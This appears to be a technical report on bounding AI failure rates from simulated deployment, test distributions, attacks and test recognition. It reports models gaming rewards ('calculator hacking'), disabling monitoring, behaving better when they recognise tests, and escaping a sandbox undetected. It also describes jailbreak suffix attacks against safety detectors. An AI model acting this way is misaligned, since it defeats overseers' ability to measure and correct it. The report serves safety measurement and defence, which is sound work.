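GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and OpenAI had no grader for it at the time. Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have given warning before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

They also put a formal upper limit on how common any kind of misaligned behaviour missed by the audit could be in GPT-5.4's real traffic. They assumed that the audit finds every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten such kinds. Dividing a 5% chance of error among ten kinds allows 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected 20 times in the sample has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is about 2.9 per 100,000. The audit found nothing new,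 so if the assumptions hold, no unlisted kind of misaligned behaviour was more common than this rate, with 95% confidence. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the audit's sensitivity, which only the calculator-hacking example supports.

### Whether the model can recognise a test

A model may behave better in tests it can distinguish from real use, which would make the measured failure rate too low. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

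The traditional tests included mathematics competitions, coding benchmarks, and tests for scheming. The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In their chains of thought, models mentioned an alignment evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. These measurements show that replayed conversations look much more like real use than the traditional tests do, but not how much those tests understate failures.

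### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other systems. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat such a task on live systems, because the model might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With no extra information for the tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four aids:

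- the original conversation, including the real tools' responses
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This figure depends on how good the judge is, and two continuations can look equally real while their failure rates differ. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks gave better evidence, because the rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, simulation predicted more severe misaligned actions than GPT-5.5 had taken, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

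OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged severe misaligned behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. They don't overlap, so sampling error is not the main reason to doubt this result.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger concern. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but the check can only exclude tasks in which a model put its awareness into words.

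### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers without access to OpenAI's logs can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error in the forecast rates was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for prefixes from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

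Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to support a claim with a small tolerance. The errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

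A public set of conversations allows comparisons between companies, which can't show each other their users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to look for anything misaligned in the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

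### Rare failures and new uses

Simulation can only find failures that occur on the sampled prefixes. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards (importance sampling). They still recommend adversarial testing for rare catastrophic failures.

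Replaying old conversations also holds users' behaviour fixed. The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how a user would respond to the new model and where the conversation would go. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but all the models in the study were fairly similar successors within one series. If a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, people would start asking for it, and the old logs would contain few such requests no matter how many conversations the developer replayed.

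## Choosing an input distribution and defending it

Replayed conversations, generated prompts and random images in a ball all come from distributions that somebody chose, and more sampling can't show that the choice was good. The choice can matter a great deal, as when DeepSeek-R1's intervals under two of QRLLM's distributions didn't overlap. Anyone who publishes a limit therefore has to explain why the chosen distribution is the relevant one and how much worse the limit could get if real use differs from it.

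### Four sources compared

| Source | What it represents | Who can inspect it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a region | Every input in the region, counted equally | Anyone, from the definition | Widen the region to include inputs that never fail |
| Prompt program | The programmer's choice of topics, wordings and weights | Anyone who has the code | Write mild templates, or train the model on the program's prompts |
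| Benchmark | Questions that its makers wrote and kept | Anyone, if it is public, though the selection often isn't | Train on the questions, or report the best of several benchmarks |
| Usage log | What recent users asked an earlier model | Usually only the company | Leave out awkward traffic, or pick a favourable month |

Widening a region can lower the failure probability because that probability is an average over the region. If a model fails on 2% of a region's inputs and someone doubles the region by adding inputs on which the model never fails, the failure probability under the uniform distribution drops to 1% without any change to the model.

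Training a model on prompts generated by a program is harder to object to than training it on a fixed benchmark, where it can memorise the answers. A statistical claim about the program's prompts stays true because the model does handle them, but it becomes a poorer guide to similar prompts that the program can't produce. Testers can check for this by keeping some templates private and comparing the model's failure rates on the private and public ones.

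A usage log comes closest to actual use, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what it contains. Zhao notes that important kinds of task may also be sparse in logs, and that recorded feedback is selective. Logs also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. Zhao proposes checking whether a profile helps predict outcomes in later operation, which a company can test on each new month of traffic.

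### How much worse a limit can get

Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test and D(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose no input is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in the test, so D(x) ≤ κT(x) for every x. With q(x) as the failure probability on input x,

Σ D(x) q(x) ≤ κ Σ T(x) q(x) ≤ κε

If a model answers 1,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure probability on the test distribution is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If no input is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test distribution (κ = 5), the limit for deployment is 1.5%. This limit can't be improved without knowing where the failures are, because the failure probability would rise fivefold if every failing input became five times as common.

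Some deployment inputs will usually violate the condition, perhaps because they never appear in the test. If such inputs make up a share δ of use, the limit becomes κε + δ, since at worst they all fail. In the example, if 2% of use consists of inputs absent from the test, the limit rises from 1.5% to 3.5%, and those inputs account for more than half of it.

It is easy to underestimate κ. Suppose a prompt program makes 20 independent choices, and real users pick each option at most 1.2 times as often as the program does. A whole prompt could then be about 38 (1.2²⁰) times as likely to come from real users as from the program, which would raise a limit of 0.3% to 11.5%.

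A company that monitors only broad types of request can also underestimate κ. Zhao models the wording of requests as a second distribution, separate from the operational profile. Each distribution has its own ratio, and κ is the product of the two. If a type of request becomes up to twice as common, and some wordings within that type become up to three times as common, κ is 6, but a chart of request types would show only the doubling.

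### Limits for separate subregions

When testers can't predict the mix of requests, they can certify each part of the region separately, as in the example of Amira and Ben. If the failure rate is below 1% in every part, it is also below 1% for any mixture of them.

Suppose testers want 95% joint confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% in each of ten subregions. If they divide the chance of error equally, they need 528 passes without a failure in each subregion, or 5,280 in total, compared with 299 to establish the same limit for one fixed mixture. Each subregion then has its own limit, so if one has a single failure, its limit rises to about 1.4% and the other nine stay at 1%.

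Testers can run fewer tests if they commit in advance to making the claim only if all ten subregions pass without a failure. They then need just 299 passes in each. If the claim is false, at least one subregion has a failure probability above 1%, and that subregion has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. But if there is a failure in any subregion, the testers can't make any claim.

Both designs assume that the distribution within each subregion stays the same. A limit for "medical questions" still holds if their share of the traffic changes, but it may not hold if they shift from colds to drug doses. Finer subregions reduce this problem but require more tests.

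Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, fits a conformal threshold that varies with chosen features of the input, such as its topic. With high probability over the calibration sample, coverage is then close to the target simultaneously under every nonnegative weighting of the inputs that is linear in those features. For d groups and n calibration cases, the main error term for a group with share π of the population grows with √(d log n/(πn)). This term is therefore ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of cases as for the whole population. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't give developers a threshold they could publish.

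Testers often know the mix only roughly. Suppose the joint limits are 0.2% for factual questions, 1% for coding and 6% for jailbreaks, and the testers expect factual questions to make up 60% to 90% of use, coding 10% to 30%, and jailbreaks at most 5%. The worst mix in these ranges has the maximum share of jailbreaks (5%) and coding (30%), which leaves 65% for factual questions and gives a limit of 0.73%. Without the ranges, the limit would be 6%, because all the traffic could be jailbreaks. The 0.73% limit depends on the ranges, so the testers need evidence for those as well.

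Zhao suggests treating wording the same way. When nobody knows how often users choose each phrasing, the assessor can take the worst result over a justified set of candidate distributions.

### Correcting for a known shift

Testers sometimes learn exactly how use differs from the test, for example when the first month's traffic arrives. They can then weight each tested prompt by the ratio w(x) = D(x)/T(x), just as they can weight whole types of task by their usage shares.

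One way to use the weights is to keep each prompt with probability w(x)/κ and drop the rest, without looking at the results. The prompts that remain are an i.i.d. sample from the deployment distribution, so the standard Clopper–Pearson limit applies to them. On average, 1,000/κ of 1,000 prompts remain, or 200 if κ is 5. With no failures among 200 prompts, the limit is 1.49%, almost the same as the 1.5% that comes from knowing κ alone.

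Knowing the weights helps more when some prompts have failed. If 10 of the 1,000 prompts failed, the test limit is 1.69%, and multiplying by 5 gives 8.5%. But if all ten were prompts that real users hardly ever send, the random selection would probably drop them all, and the limit would still be about 1.49%.

A weighted average of the results uses every prompt instead of discarding most of them, but a few large weights can dominate it. Zhao recommends checking for extreme weights and reporting the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². In a sample of 1,000 prompts, if 990 have a weight of 0.5 and the other ten have a weight of 50.5, the effective sample size is about 39.

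### A worst case over many distributions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, compute a bound over a whole set of distributions for safety detectors, models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. The defences they study randomly alter a prompt before the detector classifies it. Each prompt therefore produces a distribution of altered prompts, and an attacker who edits the original shifts that distribution. Whatever the attacker writes, the number of edited tokens and the kind of random alteration determine the maximum size of the shift.

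Random masking illustrates the bound. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability 90%, and the detector flags 95% of the masked versions of a harmful prompt. If an attacker replaces two tokens, the mask hides both with probability 0.9², or 81%, and the detector's input is then the same as it would have been without the attack. In the other 19% of cases, at worst the detector flagged every version before the edit and flags none after it. It therefore still flags at least 95% − 19%, or 76%, of the masked versions. With five replaced tokens the guaranteed minimum is 54%, and with six it falls below half.

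Chen and colleagues derive the best possible bound of this type by treating it as a knapsack problem and selecting first the altered prompts whose probability changes most in the attacker's favour. Using random token replacement as the noise, they certified a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 edited tokens on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The average for a Llama-3-8B detector was 6.41 when the attacker could edit only a suffix.

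These numbers are small compared with the 20-token suffixes used in the same study's attacks, which are far longer than either certificate covers. The bounds also apply only to the detector's decision, and the model may still refuse a harmful prompt that the detector misses.

### Attackers have no fixed distribution

An attacker chooses inputs after seeing how the model responds. If the developer blocks one kind of prompt, the attacker moves to another. The distribution of attacks therefore depends on the model and its defences, so last year's attack log may not represent attacks on the current model.

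An attacker who keeps sending one failing prompt with a test probability of one in ten million raises κ to ten million. A limit that covered every possible attacker would be a worst-case claim, because it would have to cover one who always sends the worst prompt. Zhao recommends supporting security claims with adversarial testing and game-theoretic or worst-case reasoning, since a low average failure probability can't establish them.

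Testers can still make a statistical claim about a specified attack procedure if they treat each complete attack as one trial. In each trial, they draw a harmful request from a stated distribution, run the attack with a fixed budget, and record whether it gets a harmful response. If none of 300 independent attacks gets one, then with 95% confidence the procedure succeeds on at most 0.99% of requests from that distribution.

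The claim applies only to that procedure, and small changes to an attack can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text, using 50 prompts and three random seeds.

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack, up to 500 search steps | 99.3% |
| Same attack, 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, a fresh start on every prompt | 36.0% |
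| 100 steps, text split into tokens inconsistently | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, aimed at the model without its filter | 8.0% |

A developer who had tried only the last version of the attack could have reported a 92% success rate for the defence. The strongest version, with full access to the model and its filter, succeeded almost every time. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker with less information should do no better, so a strong attack with full access gives a cautious estimate for weaker attackers. The last two rows show that the estimate is cautious only if the attack is well built.

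The third row also affects the statistics. In the full attack, the search on each prompt starts from the suffix found for the previous one, so the trials aren't independent. To get a valid Clopper–Pearson limit, testers could find a starting suffix on separate prompts and begin every trial from that same suffix.

A failed attack may also just mean the search was too weak. Against three defences that add randomness, the attack failed on 64% to 82% of prompts for the same model. Chen and colleagues doubt that the defences are as robust as these figures suggest, because a 20-token suffix is long enough to change a request's apparent meaning. They think the randomness made the model's failures harder to find but did not remove them.

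### Models that recognise tests

All the corrections so far assume that the model responds to a given input the same way in testing and in deployment. For fixed weights and settings this is true by definition, provided that "input" means everything the model reads, including the system prompt, file names and tool outputs. Testers usually match only the users' messages. If something else in the input reveals that it is a test, the complete inputs that occur in deployment never occur in the test, so κ is infinite even if every user message is exactly as frequent as in deployment.

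The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

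Part of the problem is that models may recognize tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

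A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. But the model raised that possibility in 96% of trials. If testers ran 1,000 trials and trusted only the other 4%, they would have 40 trials, and seeing no failures in 40 supports an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 7.2%. Even in some of those 40, the model may have recognized the test without saying so.

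The direction of the error is uncertain too. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. They attribute this to models guessing the purpose of a test, often wrongly.

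A smaller experiment found the effect that people usually worry about, a model behaving better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested only one line in one environment, but a limit on Fable 5.2's cheating rate computed with that line in the prompt would be badly wrong for the same task without it.

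Developers can run this comparison on a random sample of their own test prompts and publish the difference, and cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they should. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema found little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

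It also helps to measure test recognition in more than one way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so. The detection rates from OpenAI's replayed conversations show why realistic prompts are worth the effort, but later models may be able to tell the difference even if current ones can't.

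### What aviation and medical regulators ask for

Regulators of other safety-critical products have long asked manufacturers to say, before testing a product, where it will be used. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes three definitions central to that guidance: a concept of operations, an operational domain for the whole system, and an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning part. The ODD sets out the conditions in which that part is meant to work, such as ranges of weather, altitude and lighting for a camera that detects runways. EASA expects applicants to show that their data are complete and representative with respect to the ODD.

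An ODD is closer to an input region than to an input distribution. It defines which conditions can occur but not how often they do, and estimating a failure probability requires both. Zhao makes the same point about self-driving cars, where an assessor needs a list of scenarios and the probability of each.

EASA's guidance deals with the gap between test and use in several ways:

- The system should detect inputs outside the ODD and have another safe way to operate when they occur. EASA acknowledges that detection is much harder for images and language than for simple sensor readings.
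- Applicants should look for parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated, and respond with design changes or restrictions on use.
- Because the statistical bounds hold only on average over inputs, applicants should add margins to the performance they require.
- Before the system enters service, applicants should define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their assumptions still hold, including those about the ODD.

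The last of these would suit the ratio bound well. A company that claims 1.5% on the assumption that κ is at most 5 could track the share of each type of request and withdraw the claim if any share rises above five times its share in the test. This would catch only some violations, because wording can still shift within a type.

EASA handles deliberate attacks in a separate security assessment. It warns that a machine-learning system's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. For now, regardless of test results, it excludes machine learning from the most critical functions.

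The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device for its intended use, which includes the patients it is for. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for machine learning that call for test data representing the intended patient population in characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. The principles also call for test sets independent of the training data and for tests under clinically relevant conditions.

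A representative sample can still leave the error rate for a small group uncertain. If one in ten patients in the population is over 80, a representative sample of 300 includes only about 30 of them. If the device makes no errors on any of the 300, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 0.99% for all patients but 9.5% for those over 80.

Neither approach transfers directly to a general-purpose chatbot, because it is intended for anyone who wants to use it. A company that builds a product on such a model can apply them more easily, because it can say who its users are and refuse requests outside the product's purpose.

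### What a published claim should disclose

Zhao considers a record good if independent assessors could use it to reconstruct the same claim and see when that claim needs to be reassessed. The table applies this test to an invented airline booking assistant.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input region | English conversations about existing bookings, up to 20 messages |
| Input distribution | Random draw from the March log; reasons for choosing it; code for the draw |
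| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings |
| Failure criterion and grader | Wrong fare, date or refund advice; two trained reviewers, with their rate of disagreement |
| Sample | 1,200 conversations from different customers, one run each, size fixed in advance |
| Exclusions | Conversations with attachments, 6% of the log |
| Other tests | Two earlier versions failed; fresh sample, with the chance of error divided among the versions |
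| Result | 4 failures; one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, with its confidence level |
| Changes in use | Limit if any kind of request becomes twice as common; separate limits for refunds and rebookings |
| Attacks | Not covered, or the exact procedure and its budget |
| Test recognition | How often the model mentioned a test, and the difference when told of one |
| Expiry | Review in six months, or after any change to the model, prompt or grader |

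If this had been the only version tested, four failures in 1,200 would give an upper limit on the failure probability of 0.76% at 95% confidence, or 1.5% with κ = 2. Both limits apply only to the 94% of logged conversations that the test could have drawn. If all the excluded conversations failed, the overall failure probability could be almost 7% even with no change in use.

Exclusions can also change a headline figure. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment that models were told to escape, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, according to 凤凰网. That percentage excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The 45% therefore applies only to a model that is already trying to escape, while the estimate for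 one that has just been told to is 16%.
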